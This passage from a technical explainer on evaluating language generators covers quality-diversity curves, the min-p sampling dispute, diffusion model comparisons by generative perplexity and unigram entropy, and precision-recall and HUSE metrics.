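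Caccia and colleagues tested a simpler version that keeps only samples above a chosen likelihood. It matched token-by-token temperature where diversity was high and did better where quality was high, but sampling became exponentially slower as they raised the threshold. Stochastic beam search, which repeatedly samples continuations and keeps the most likely ones, also gave a better trade-off. However, each increase in the number of texts it keeps caused a large jump along the curve. They recommended token-by-token temperature for evaluation, because it is fast and can be adjusted to move smoothly along the curve, and the slower methods for getting the best samples.

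### Comparing decoding methods

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of curve to compare decoding methods on one model, GPT-2 Large. They tested 20 configurations: temperature, top-k, top-p and selective sampling at five settings each. They measured each configuration's quality by its average result, from −1 to 1, in the study's 38,000 paired ratings, and its diversity by an estimate of its entropy.

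Pure sampling had the highest entropy and the worst ratings. Quality rose as entropy fell for every method. Temperature, top-k and top-p gave similar quality over a wide range of entropy and differed only at low entropy, where top-p was best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Comparing them at a single entropy level could therefore have shown either similar quality or a clear advantage for top-p, depending on the level.

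Selective sampling did worse than the other three methods throughout, although it is close to the theoretical optimum and a similar method did well in Caccia and colleagues' experiments. The results probably differ because Caccia and colleagues measured quality with a language model's score, which resembles the log-probability in the proof, while Zhang and colleagues used human judgments.

The quality scores are relative, because each text competes only with texts from other configurations. Adding a very bad configuration would raise all the other scores, so the scores are not comparable across studies. The ranking also comes from short news continuations by a single model.

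### Fair tuning and the min-p dispute

A method can also look better because its supporters tried more settings. If every setting is equally good and the scores differ only by random error, the best of ten scores will average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, and the best of 100 about 2.5. This problem was part of a dispute in 2025 about min-p sampling, a truncation method that Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*.

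Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 80%, the cut-off is 8%. If the top token has only 10%, the cut-off is 1%, and many more tokens survive. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. These are their accuracy figures for Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the GSM8K mathematics problems:

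| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 6.2% |

Min-p is far more accurate than top-p at temperature 1.5, but both methods are much more accurate at low temperatures. With commonly used settings, the best low-temperature scores are 40.3% for min-p and 40.0% for top-p. Min-p with an unusually high fraction of 0.7 reached 44.1% at temperature 0.7. The high-temperature result matters only if min-p at high temperature also gives more variety than top-p at a lower temperature.

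Equal temperatures do not guarantee equal diversity. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. At temperature 3 with a fraction of 0.7, a token must have been at least $0.7^3$, or 34%, as likely as the top token before the temperature change. In a mathematics problem that often leaves a single token, so the outputs may vary little despite the high temperature. Min-p scored 40.4% with these settings, close to the 39.4% from always choosing the most likely token.

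In their reanalysis, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) ran 18 models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. To give each method equal tuning, they drew $N$ of its settings at random, kept the best score, and averaged this over 150 repetitions, for every $N$ from 1 to 100. Pure sampling had only the 31 temperatures to choose from. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post of the same title that the choice of method made little difference for 15 models, and that top-p did better on the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with another format, and min-p did better on two models.

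Tuning was unequal in another test, in which GPT-4 Turbo judged creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues counted about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for pure sampling. Results in Nguyen and colleagues' appendix suggest that luck contributed to min-p's lead. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, but the same setting with another random seed won 52.9%. The best top-p setting won 51.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points.

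Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the human evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity, and concluded that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings". Their test pooled all the settings, including one with a top-p value of 0.1, which allows very little variety. They also collected ratings for pure sampling but left them out of the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with top-p and pure sampling in 12 separate tests at the more diverse settings. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

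That correction does not show that the methods are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, but the comparisons are not independent, because several use the same people's ratings of the same min-p stories. Each configuration also had only three stories, so even a significant difference might reflect those particular stories.

Nguyen and colleagues answered earlier versions of these objections by revising their paper before the critics published theirs in June 2025. They added the missing ratings in March and reported a second human study, which they said supported their findings. The critics replied that in the new data min-p led only at settings where its own scores were lower than at other settings. The second study also applied temperature before truncation, whereas the first had applied it afterwards. The order can greatly change a word's probability. In one of Nguyen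 and colleagues' examples, the next word is "light" with a probability of 98.3% or "sunlight" with 1.3%. With a min-p fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 3, "sunlight" has a 19% chance if temperature is applied first and no chance if truncation is applied first.

The revised paper also defended comparing methods at fixed temperatures because users choose a specific temperature in practice. Such comparisons can guide someone who has to use a high temperature, but they do not show that a method has a better trade-off between quality and diversity. The same paper gives stronger evidence in a frontier with 20 settings for each method. It plots accuracy on GSM8K, measured by majority vote over several attempts, against the variety of the correct answers. Min-p was closer to the best available trade-off than top-p.

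The critics' sweep measured only accuracy, so it does not refute this frontier. It does show that min-p, with fractions up to 0.3, offers no general advantage for getting the most accurate answers. Schaeffer (2026) has since repeated the objections to the human ratings. Whether min-p gives more variety at the same quality remains open, because the frontier covers one small model and one kind of task.

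To guard against settings that score well by chance, evaluators can give every method the same number of trials, then draw new samples at the chosen settings and plot the new scores. This matters especially when the curve goes through only the best of many points, because random errors then push it outwards. A comparison of best scores can also hide the practical advantage of a method that works well at most settings. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), for example, reports low sensitivity to the settings of its new truncation method, whose choice of which tokens to keep does not depend on temperature.

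### Other settings to vary

For diffusion models, an evaluator can also vary the number of sampling steps. With more steps, the model fills in fewer tokens at once, so it makes fewer errors like "New Angeles", but sampling takes longer. A curve drawn this way therefore mixes changes in quality, diversity and computing time. A separate temperature curve for each of several step counts is clearer. It is also clearer to compare models that take the same time per text, since a step may take longer in one model than in another. The software should use 64-bit numbers, because the rounding error that Zheng and colleagues found grows with the number of steps.

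Temperature does not control all the randomness in some models. FM-GAN, one of the models in the news experiment, draws a set of random numbers before it generates the first word, so its output still varied at temperature zero. Caccia and colleagues had to reduce the spread of those numbers as well as the temperature to cover enough of the curve.

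## Reading the curves and deciding between models

One model dominates another if its quality is better at every level of diversity, and the choice is then easy. Caccia and colleagues found that an ordinary language model dominated text GANs. Often, though, curves cross or cover different ranges, and the ranking depends on where the evaluator compares them. Most recent examples come from diffusion model papers, which plot generative perplexity against unigram entropy, with low perplexity and high entropy counted as good.

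### Dominance and crossing curves

One operating point dominates another if it is better on both axes. *Unifusion* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted GPT-2 models to uniform-state diffusion and traced their curves by changing the number of sampling steps. At 256 steps, its medium-sized model had a generative perplexity of 71.5 and a unigram entropy of 5.667. DiffuGPT-M, a model of the same size, had 90.6 and 5.647. Both differences are several times larger than the spread across five random seeds, so the *Unifusion* model dominates at this setting.

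It is a much weaker claim that no rival beats a model on both axes. Unifusion-S, the small version, meets that standard at 256 steps, but none of these three points dominates another:

| Model and number of steps | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Published sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unifusion-S, 256 | 97.8 | 5.26 | Readable text about farming |
| DiffuGPT-S, 16 | 494.5 | 5.51 | Close to noise |
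| SEDD (masked), 256 | 60.0 | 5.01 | Repeated times and numbers |

Noise has high entropy and repetitive text has low perplexity, so a bad generator can avoid being dominated by being extreme on one axis.

When curves cross, each model is better over part of the range. In *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026), the paper's new models had lower perplexity than two versions of ELF, a continuous diffusion model, but only at entropies between 5.0 and 5.2 nats. At higher entropies, the larger ELF models did better. Naming an overall winner would be misleading, because the better choice depends on how much variety the user needs.

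### Comparing at matched diversity or quality

An evaluator can compare models at matched diversity by choosing an entropy and reading each model's perplexity at that value, or at matched quality by choosing a perplexity and comparing entropies. The measured points rarely fall exactly on the chosen value, so the evaluator interpolates between the nearest points on either side, but extending a curve beyond its last point would be guesswork.

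*Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids interpolation by taking each model's lowest perplexity among all settings with at least a given entropy. However, those settings include a penalty on tokens already in the text. This penalty raises unigram entropy directly, even if the model doesn't produce a wider range of texts.

Matching can also show that a change of settings sacrifices more quality than necessary to gain variety. In *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026), raising a sampler setting called $k$ from 1 to 4 increased both entropy and perplexity at every temperature. Where the curves overlapped, however, keeping $k=1$ and raising the temperature generally gave the same entropy with lower perplexity. Higher values of $k$ were useful only for reaching entropies that $k=1$ did not reach.

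The same method can show time savings. In *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, a new masked model using 64 steps had lower perplexity than a standard one using up to 1,024 steps, with almost the same entropy.

Some generators have no temperature curve. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) tests a sampler that temperature does not affect, so it appears as a single point for each number of steps. An evaluator can compare that point with another model's curve at the same entropy, but cannot tell how the sampler would perform at other entropies.

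### Distance from the diagonal

The plot has a simple geometry if the horizontal axis shows true joint entropy per token instead of unigram entropy. Let $x=H(Q)/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in each text, and let $y$ be the logarithm of generative perplexity. Because $y$ is the sum of the generator's entropy and its divergence from the scorer, per token, subtracting $x$ leaves only the divergence:

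$$y-x=\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)$$

The divergence is therefore the generator's height above the diagonal line $y=x$. No generator can lie below the diagonal, and all generators on a line parallel to it have the same divergence from the scorer. If two generators have the same entropy, the one with lower perplexity is closer to the scorer. If neither generator dominates the other, the evaluator can still compare their divergences by computing $y-x$ for each.

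The wide generator from the five-output example shows how the distance changes along a curve. We again assume a perfect scorer, so $R$ is the human distribution.

| Temperature | Joint entropy, $x$ | Log generative perplexity, $y$ | Generative perplexity | KL to human text, $y-x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.544 | 1.719 | 5.58 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 1.398 | 1.433 | 4.19 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 1.315 | 1.334 | 3.80 | 0.019 |
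| 0.25 | 1.075 | 1.152 | 3.17 | 0.078 |

Lowering the generator's temperature from 1 to 0.4 removes most of the excess nonsense and improves the match with human text. Below about 0.4, the match gets worse because the generator writes A too often, but perplexity keeps improving. Between 0.4 and 0.25, the logarithm of perplexity falls by 0.18 and entropy falls by 0.24, so the divergence rises by 0.06. Someone who chose the temperature by perplexity alone would keep lowering it until the generator wrote only A.

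This can also happen with real models. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) splits the average surprise per token into entropy and divergence for several samplers. For LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, going from 8 to 16 steps improved both perplexity and divergence. Going from 16 to 32 steps lowered perplexity by about a third, from 33.7 to 22.8, but did not improve divergence, which rose slightly from 1.185 to 1.200 nats. That rise is too small to mean much, since it comes from one random seed.

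### The best possible curve

There is a limit to how low the perplexity of any generator can be at a given entropy. The previous section showed that, at each level of entropy, whole-text temperature gives the highest average log-probability under a model. With the scorer in the model's place, the highest average log-probability means the lowest generative perplexity. The limit for every possible generator is therefore the scorer's own distribution under whole-text temperature, a result that Zhang and colleagues prove:

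$$R_T(x)=\frac{R(x)^{1/T}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

The best possible curve touches the diagonal at $T=1$, because $R_1$ is the scorer's own distribution. The curve's slope at each point equals the temperature there. Below $T=1$, perplexity therefore keeps falling as entropy falls, but too slowly to stay on the diagonal. The curve ends at zero entropy, where the generator writes only the scorer's most probable text.

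The best possible curve also helps explain the wide generator's scores. At temperature 0.25, the generator's entropy is 1.075 nats. The smallest possible divergence at that entropy is 0.068, so most of the generator's divergence of 0.078 is unavoidable. At temperature 0.4, its entropy almost exactly matches that of human text, where the smallest possible divergence is practically zero. Its divergence of 0.019 there comes from producing outputs in the wrong proportions, which retraining could correct.

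With a real scorer such as GPT-2 Large, human text falls short of the best possible curve. It lies above the diagonal by its divergence from the scorer, which is positive because GPT-2 Large does not predict human text perfectly. A generator could therefore score better than human text by matching GPT-2 Large more closely. Nobody can compute the best possible curve for long texts, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text.

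### Three models on the same curves

Pynadath and colleagues made the case for using these curves to compare small diffusion models. They studied MDLM, Duo and CANDI, a hybrid of discrete and continuous diffusion. The models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and learned from OpenWebText. The researchers first plotted generative perplexity against the number of steps, using three combinations of temperatures. These are the temperatures, with the unigram entropy at 64 steps in brackets:

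| Combination | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.925 (5.42) | 1.0 (5.57) | 0.875 (5.33) |
| Second | 1.0 (5.69) | 0.9 (5.28) | 0.925 (5.58) |
| Third | 0.9 (5.32) | 1.0 (5.57) | 0.95 (5.62) |

Each combination gave a different ranking, although no temperature changed by more than 0.1. CANDI had the lowest entropy in the first combination, Duo in the second and MDLM in the third. Pynadath and colleagues describe the entropies as within about 0.3 nats of each other. That fits the first and third combinations at 64 steps, but in the second the spread is 0.41 nats at 64 steps and 0.82 nats at 8 steps.

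A temperature sweep shows that the conflicting rankings come from different points on the same three curves. It also shows that evaluators have to match entropy closely. In the interactive version of the paper, MDLM with 128 steps has a perplexity of 60.6 at an entropy of 5.43 and 43.8 at 5.30. A drop of 0.13 nats, which would be hard to notice in the text, lowers perplexity by 28%.

The researchers measured the entropy of human texts in OpenWebText to decide where to compare the curves. The mean was 5.43 nats, and the middle half of the texts fell between 5.37 and 5.55. They recommend this range as the most relevant, with 5.21 to 5.66 as a wider alternative. At 5.43 nats and 128 steps, Duo was best with a perplexity of 57.3, followed by MDLM with 60.6 and CANDI with 67.0.

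The researchers also compared the models at a perplexity of 17.54, the held-out perplexity of a left-to-right model on the same corpus. CANDI had the highest entropy there, so the ranking depends on whether the evaluator matches human entropy or human perplexity. The comparison at matched entropy is more relevant to human-like text. Duo's entropy is already down to 4.83 at a perplexity of 27.4. Lowering its perplexity to 17.54 would reduce its entropy further, and few human texts are that repetitive.

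Pynadath and colleagues compared each model's curve after 50,000 training steps with the curve of a version trained for 1,000,000. The two curves were nearly identical for all three models. They conclude that 50,000 steps are probably enough to tell whether a new method is promising, so early tests can use much less compute.

They also give two possible reasons for the similarity. Models of this size may stop improving early, or generative perplexity may fail to detect later improvements. Longer training usually helps on other tasks, so the second explanation is plausible. If it is right, two models with the same curve could still differ considerably in ability.

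### A later comparison with a different ranking

Sakurai, Pynadath and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion*, used the same kind of curve to test a new model called Simplax. They sampled each model at 15 temperatures from 0.84 to 1.12 and reported the one whose entropy was closest to that of human text, which they put at 5.44 nats. Three of their models also appear in the earlier study. All these perplexities are for 128 steps:

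| Model | Pynadath and colleagues | Sakurai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duo | 57.3 | 94.4 |
| MDLM | 60.6 | 65.4 |
| CANDI | 67.0 | 67.2 |

Duo went from first to last. Small differences in entropy could explain most of the change for MDLM, but not the 65% increase for Duo. The higher score is consistent with a separate test by Franca and Tong. With 1,024 steps and an entropy of 5.43, they measured a perplexity of 90.8 for Duo, and Sakurai and colleagues measured 88.2. Differences in the sampling software or the trained models may explain the lower score in the first study. A temperature sweep removes only one source of disagreement between papers, so rerunning all the models with the same code is safer than copying published curves.

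Sakurai and colleagues also mark the sweeps that never come within 0.05 nats of human entropy. They compared versions of Simplax that differed only in the concentration setting. At 1,024 steps, the version with the highest concentration had a perplexity of 32.3, and the version with one-tenth of that concentration had 56.2. These scores are not comparable, because the first version's entropy never got closer to the human value than 5.15. They left ELF out of the main comparison for the same reason.

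Even the matched scores differ slightly in entropy. At 128 steps, LangFlow, the continuous diffusion model from *LangFlow* (2026), had a perplexity of 60.2 at an entropy of 5.42, while Simplax trained from scratch had 63.4 at 5.46. If perplexity changes with entropy as steeply as it does for MDLM, a gap of 0.04 nats changes perplexity by about 10%, twice the difference between the two scores. These figures therefore do not show which model is better at equal entropy. Interpolating between neighbouring temperatures would reduce the mismatch.

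### Testing the assumptions

Pynadath and colleagues state three assumptions that must hold for a lower curve to mean a smaller divergence from human text. The scorer must be a good substitute for human text, generative perplexity must rank generators in the same order as their true cross-entropy does, and unigram entropy must rank them in the same order as their true joint entropy does.

They defend the first assumption on the grounds that GPT-2's training data came from a similar collection of web pages. But the choice of scorer can reverse a ranking. Sakurai and colleagues scored the same samples with GPT-2 Large and with Llama-2 7B, a larger model from Meta. At 1,024 steps, MDLM and LangFlow had almost equal entropies, 5.40 and 5.41. MDLM had the lower perplexity under GPT-2 Large, 55.1 against 68.3, but the higher perplexity under Llama-2, 33.9 against 28.2. In *Rethinking the Roles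 of Diffusion and Decoding*, however, rescoring with two Qwen models left the order of the new models and the diffusion baselines unchanged. Using at least two scorers would show whether a ranking depends on the scorer.

The second assumption holds, apart from sampling error, if the evaluator averages the logarithms before taking the exponential. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* instead computes a perplexity for each text and averages those, which gives the worst texts more weight and does not yield the cross-entropy that the geometry requires. If a generator writes two texts with perplexities of 20 and 148, averaging the logarithms gives about 54, while averaging the perplexities gives 84. A generator whose texts all score 60 would rank worse than this one by the first method but better by the second.

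The third assumption is the weakest. As the four-letter generators showed, unigram entropy can be far from position-wise entropy, which is itself only an upper limit on joint entropy per token. A model with higher position-wise entropy can therefore have lower joint entropy. Models with equal position-wise entropy can also differ, as Free's joint entropy is four times Stutter's.

Published scores for human text show how far apart the two entropies are. Franca and Tong report a generative perplexity of 17.1 and a unigram entropy of 5.48 nats for OpenWebText. If unigram entropy were joint entropy per token, the divergence from the scorer would be

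$$\ln 17.1-5.48=2.84-5.48=-2.64$$

which is impossible, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. The figures in *Simplex Diffusion Models*, 15.2 and 5.46, give −2.74. Since human text cannot lie below the diagonal, its true joint entropy is at most 2.84 nats per token. Unigram entropy is much higher because it ignores context. After "the capital of France", for instance, the next word is much easier to predict than its overall frequency would suggest.

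The diffusion models have the same problem. A generator with a joint entropy of 5.43 nats per token could not have a perplexity below about 229, but Pynadath and colleagues measured perplexities of 57 to 67 at a unigram entropy of 5.43. The lines of equal divergence in their illustrations treat the horizontal axis as joint entropy, so readers cannot use them to measure distances on the published plots. A difference of 0.1 nats in unigram entropy may also correspond to a much larger difference in joint entropy, and the ratio may vary between models.

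If the order still held, the ranking at matched entropy would survive these errors of scale. But two trained models in Franca and Tong's tests suggest that it can fail:

| Model | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |

CoBit-M dominates Plaid on the usual plot because it has lower perplexity and higher unigram entropy, but its samples share far more phrases with one another than Plaid's do. On average across six measures of similarity to human text, Plaid ranked third of the 12 trained models and CoBit-M ranked last. A more extreme case is a sampler by Franca and Tong that outputs the same list of common words every time, yet has lower perplexity than human text at similar unigram entropies.

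### What the usual plot can still show

A plot of generative perplexity against unigram entropy has two valid uses, even if unigram entropy is a poor substitute for joint entropy. If one model has lower perplexity than another at the same unigram entropy, its advantage does not come from using fewer different words within each text. The plot also shows when a ranking depends on temperature, which a table with one setting per model would hide.

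For a single model, lowering the temperature usually reduces variety both within each text and across texts, so the curve can also help a user choose a temperature. Comparisons between models need more care because the two kinds of variety may not change together. A measure of similarity across samples, such as Self-BLEU, would have shown that CoBit-M's samples were too similar, and an evaluator could report it for every point on the curve.

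For left-to-right models, the evaluator can plot an estimate of joint entropy instead of the substitute. A point's height above the diagonal then gives the model's divergence from the scorer, which still penalises omissions only slightly.

### Reducing a curve to one number

A paper that compares many models may summarise each curve by the area under it over a range of diversity. This gives a single ranking, but it discards the information that the evaluator drew the curve to obtain. Two invented models show what can go wrong:

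| Unigram entropy | Perplexity of model 1 | Perplexity of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 30 | 40 |
| 5.4 | 50 | 55 |
| 5.6 | 110 | 90 |

With straight lines between the points, both models have an average perplexity of 60 over the whole range, so their areas are equal. Yet model 1 is clearly better for a user who needs an entropy of 5.2, and model 2 for one who needs 5.6. The choice of range can decide which model wins, because model 1 has the better area from 5.2 to 5.4 and model 2 from 5.4 to 5.6. Plotting the logarithm of perplexity instead makes model 1 win over the whole range, because the logarithm reduces the effect of its poor score at 5.6.

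Comparing models by area also treats every level of diversity as equally important. Zhang and colleagues propose maximizing quality plus $\lambda$ times entropy, which makes the weighting explicit. If quality is negative log perplexity, and the plot shows log perplexity on the vertical axis and true joint entropy on the horizontal axis, the best point has the lowest $y-\lambda x$. This quantity is the divergence from the scorer when $\lambda=1$ and log perplexity alone when $\lambda=0$.

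For the wide generator, the best of the four temperatures in the earlier table is 0.25 at $\lambda=0.5$, 0.4 at $\lambda=1$ and 1 at $\lambda=2$. Developers of a translation service and a storytelling program could therefore reasonably choose different settings, or different models, by comparing the same curves at the diversity each application needs. When no particular application is in mind, the diversity of human text is a sensible default. Anyone who reports an area should fix the range and the scale before seeing the results, and publish the curve as well.

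## Precision and recall curves against human text

A generator can be as diverse as human writing and still cover a different range of texts. Precision and recall address this by comparing the generator's output with human text directly. The curves in the last two sections have one point for each choice of decoding settings, whereas a precision-recall curve describes one generator at fixed settings. Each point on it gives a different relative weight to two errors, producing text that people would not write and failing to produce text that they would.

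### Comparing supports

The support of a distribution is the set of texts to which it gives a nonzero probability. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, define precision as the share of the generator's output that falls in the support of the reference data, and recall as the share of the reference data that falls in the generator's support:

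$$\text{precision}=\sum_{x:\,P(x)>0}Q(x),\qquad \text{recall}=\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>0}P(x)$$

In the five-output example, the narrow generator has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.70 because it never writes C, D or X. The wide generator scores 1 on both, although a tenth of its output is the nonsense output X. People write X once in a hundred attempts, so X is in the human support, and the definition ignores how much more often the generator writes it.

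Verine and colleagues point out a related weakness, that changing the temperature leaves both scores unchanged because it does not change the support.

### The full curve

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, had already proposed a definition that takes frequencies into account. It splits each distribution into a shared part $\mu$ and a remainder:

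$$P=\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\nu_P,\qquad Q=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here $\nu_P$ is the human text that the generator misses, and $\nu_Q$ is the text that it adds. If such a split exists, the generator has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$. Many splits are possible, and the curve shows the best pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

To find a pair, fix the ratio $w=\alpha/\beta$, the weight on precision. Neither remainder can be negative, so $\beta\mu(x)$ can be no larger than $P(x)$, and $w\beta\mu(x)$ can be no larger than $Q(x)$. Adding up the largest allowed value of $\beta\mu(x)$ over all texts gives the recall, and multiplying by $w$ gives the precision:

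$$\beta(w)=\sum_x\min\left(P(x),\frac{Q(x)}{w}\right),\qquad \alpha(w)=\sum_x\min\big(wP(x),\,Q(x)\big)$$

| Weight $w$ | Wide: precision | Wide: recall | Narrow: precision | Narrow: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.235 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At weight 1, the wide generator shares 0.85 of its probability with the human writers. It adds 0.15 (0.09 for X and 0.06 for D) and misses 0.15 (0.10 for A and 0.05 for B). The narrow generator shares only 0.50.

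The two curves cross at a recall of about 0.45, with the wide generator having higher precision above that point and the narrow one below it. As the weight falls towards zero, recall rises to the value from the support definition, which is 1 for the wide generator and 0.70 for the narrow one. As the weight grows, precision rises to its support value. The narrow generator reaches a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.44, but the wide one reaches it only at a recall of 0.10, because at that precision the shared part must contain the same proportion of nonsense as the generator's output.

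The wide generator covers all of the human text, and its recall at weight 4 is 0.235 only because that weight requires high precision. A low recall at a high weight therefore does not mean that a generator covers little human text. Sajjadi and colleagues suggest summarising a curve with two numbers, $F_8$ and $F_{1/8}$. Each is the highest value along the curve of a weighted average of precision and recall, which strongly favours recall in $F_8$ and precision in $F_{1/8}$. The wide generator scores 0.99 on $F_8$ and 0.91 on $F_{1/8}$, and the narrow one scores 0.68 and 0.98.

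### Overlap and the best possible classifier

At weight 1, precision and recall are equal. Their common value is the overlap of the two distributions, which is one minus a standard distance called total variation:

$$\sum_x\min\big(P(x),Q(x)\big)=1-\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Unlike the KL divergence from reference to generator, total variation stays finite when top-k sampling removes X from the wide generator. The overlap rises from 0.85 to 0.90, so the removal is an improvement by this measure.

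Overlap also has a practical meaning. Suppose a classifier sees one text, which came from a person or from the generator with equal probability, and has to guess which. The chance that the text is $x$ and human is $P(x)/2$, and the chance that it is $x$ and generated is $Q(x)/2$. The best classifier knows both distributions and picks the larger number, so it is wrong with the probability of the smaller one. Its total error is therefore

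$$\sum_x\frac12\min\big(P(x),Q(x)\big)$$

which is half the overlap. The best classifier would be wrong 42.5% of the time about the wide generator and 25% of the time about the narrow one, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same idea works at other weights. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) connects the whole curve to classifiers that compare the ratio of the two probabilities with a threshold. If a classifier labels a text as generated whenever $Q(x)>wP(x)$, then $\alpha(w)$ is $w$ times the share of human texts it mislabels plus the share of generated texts it mislabels. For the wide generator at weight 2, the classifier labels only X as generated. It mislabels 1% of human texts and 90% of generated ones, so the precision is $2\times0.01+0.90=0.92$, as in the table.

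An evaluator can therefore estimate the curve by training classifiers instead of estimating probabilities. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) recovers full curves from several methods that had measured only the two ends. A follow-up, *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025), uses binary classification to estimate whole curves and gives an upper bound on the estimation error. But a trained classifier is rarely the best possible one. If it misses a difference between human and generated text, it makes more errors, and the overlap looks larger than it is.

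### HUSE: combining human ratings with model probabilities

A human judge would be a poor substitute for the best classifier, because people cannot see what a generator leaves out. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) address this problem in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. The best classifier compares only two numbers for each text, $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$. A left-to-right model supplies $Q(x)$, and human raters can help estimate $P(x)$.

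HUSE collects 20 crowdworker ratings of how "typical" each sentence is, for 100 human and 100 generated sentences. It places each sentence on a plane by its average rating and its log-probability per word under the model, then classifies it as human or generated from its 16 nearest neighbours. The HUSE score is twice the classifier's error rate. A score of 1 means that human and generated sentences are indistinguishable, and 0 means that the classifier always separates them. On short Reddit comments, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the comment occurred.

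Repeating the test with the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any further drop when the classifier also sees the model's probabilities must come from something that raters could not notice, so Hashimoto and colleagues define the diversity score as

$$\text{HUSE-D}=1+\text{HUSE}-\text{HUSE-Q}$$

Suppose raters found A, B, C and D equally typical and X odd. The best classifier given only the ratings could use only the difference in how often X appears. HUSE-Q would be 0.91 for the wide generator and 0.99 for the narrow one, so the narrow generator would look nearly human. If the classifier also had the probabilities, HUSE would be 0.85 for the wide generator and 0.50 for the narrow one, and HUSE-D would be 0.94 and 0.51.

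The real results follow the same pattern:

| Task and generator | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, temperature 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Summarisation, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Dialogue, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, temperature 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings, copied from the training data | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
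| News sentences, temperature 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The last diversity score is recalculated from the formula, because the paper prints 1.02.

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised HUSE-Q to 0.92 in both summarisation and dialogue, so a study that relied on human ratings alone would have reported a large improvement. HUSE fell in both tasks because diversity fell by more than quality rose. With 200 sentences per score, the standard error of HUSE is about 0.06. The fall in summarisation is well beyond chance, but the fall in dialogue, from 0.56 to 0.49, could be due to chance.

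In principle, HUSE can show that a generator is far from human text but cannot prove that it is close, because better features or a better classifier might still find a difference. It also needs 4,000 ratings for each setting and the exact sampling probabilities. The need for probabilities rules out most diffusion models and any commercial model whose provider does not release them. All four tasks involved single sentences, and raters may find it harder to judge how typical a whole page is.

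### Estimating precision and recall from samples

When the probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator has only two collections of texts. Almost every long text occurs once, so exact matching would find little or no overlap even between two samples of human writing. Evaluators therefore usually compare the regions where the texts' embedding vectors lie.

Sajjadi and colleagues grouped the human and generated vectors together into 20 clusters, treated each cluster as one output, and applied the formulas for the curve. They worked mostly with images, but in a small test on sentences from five topics, recall fell as they removed topics from the second sample. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the clustering could produce misleading scores. When they restricted an image generator to its most typical outputs, many samples were close together, probably in clusters with few or no real images.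 The best-looking images then received low precision scores.

They replaced the clusters with a nearest-neighbour estimate of the two supports, which Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, adapted to text. The procedure is:

1. Draw 4,000 human texts and 4,000 generated texts.
2. Turn each text into a vector using the last layer of GPT-2 Large.
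3. Reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis, keeping 90% of the variance of the combined set.
4. Around each human vector, draw a ball that just reaches its fourth-nearest human neighbour. Together, these balls are the estimated human support. Do the same for the generated vectors.
5. Precision is the share of generated vectors inside at least one human ball. Recall is the share of human vectors inside at least one generated ball.

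Once the vectors exist, the calculation takes less than five seconds on a laptop. Le Bronnec and colleagues tested it on news articles, with world news and sport as the reference. One imitation generator supplied only world news and had low recall. Another supplied world news, sport, business and science and had low precision. MAUVE, a single score based on a related curve, was almost the same for both.

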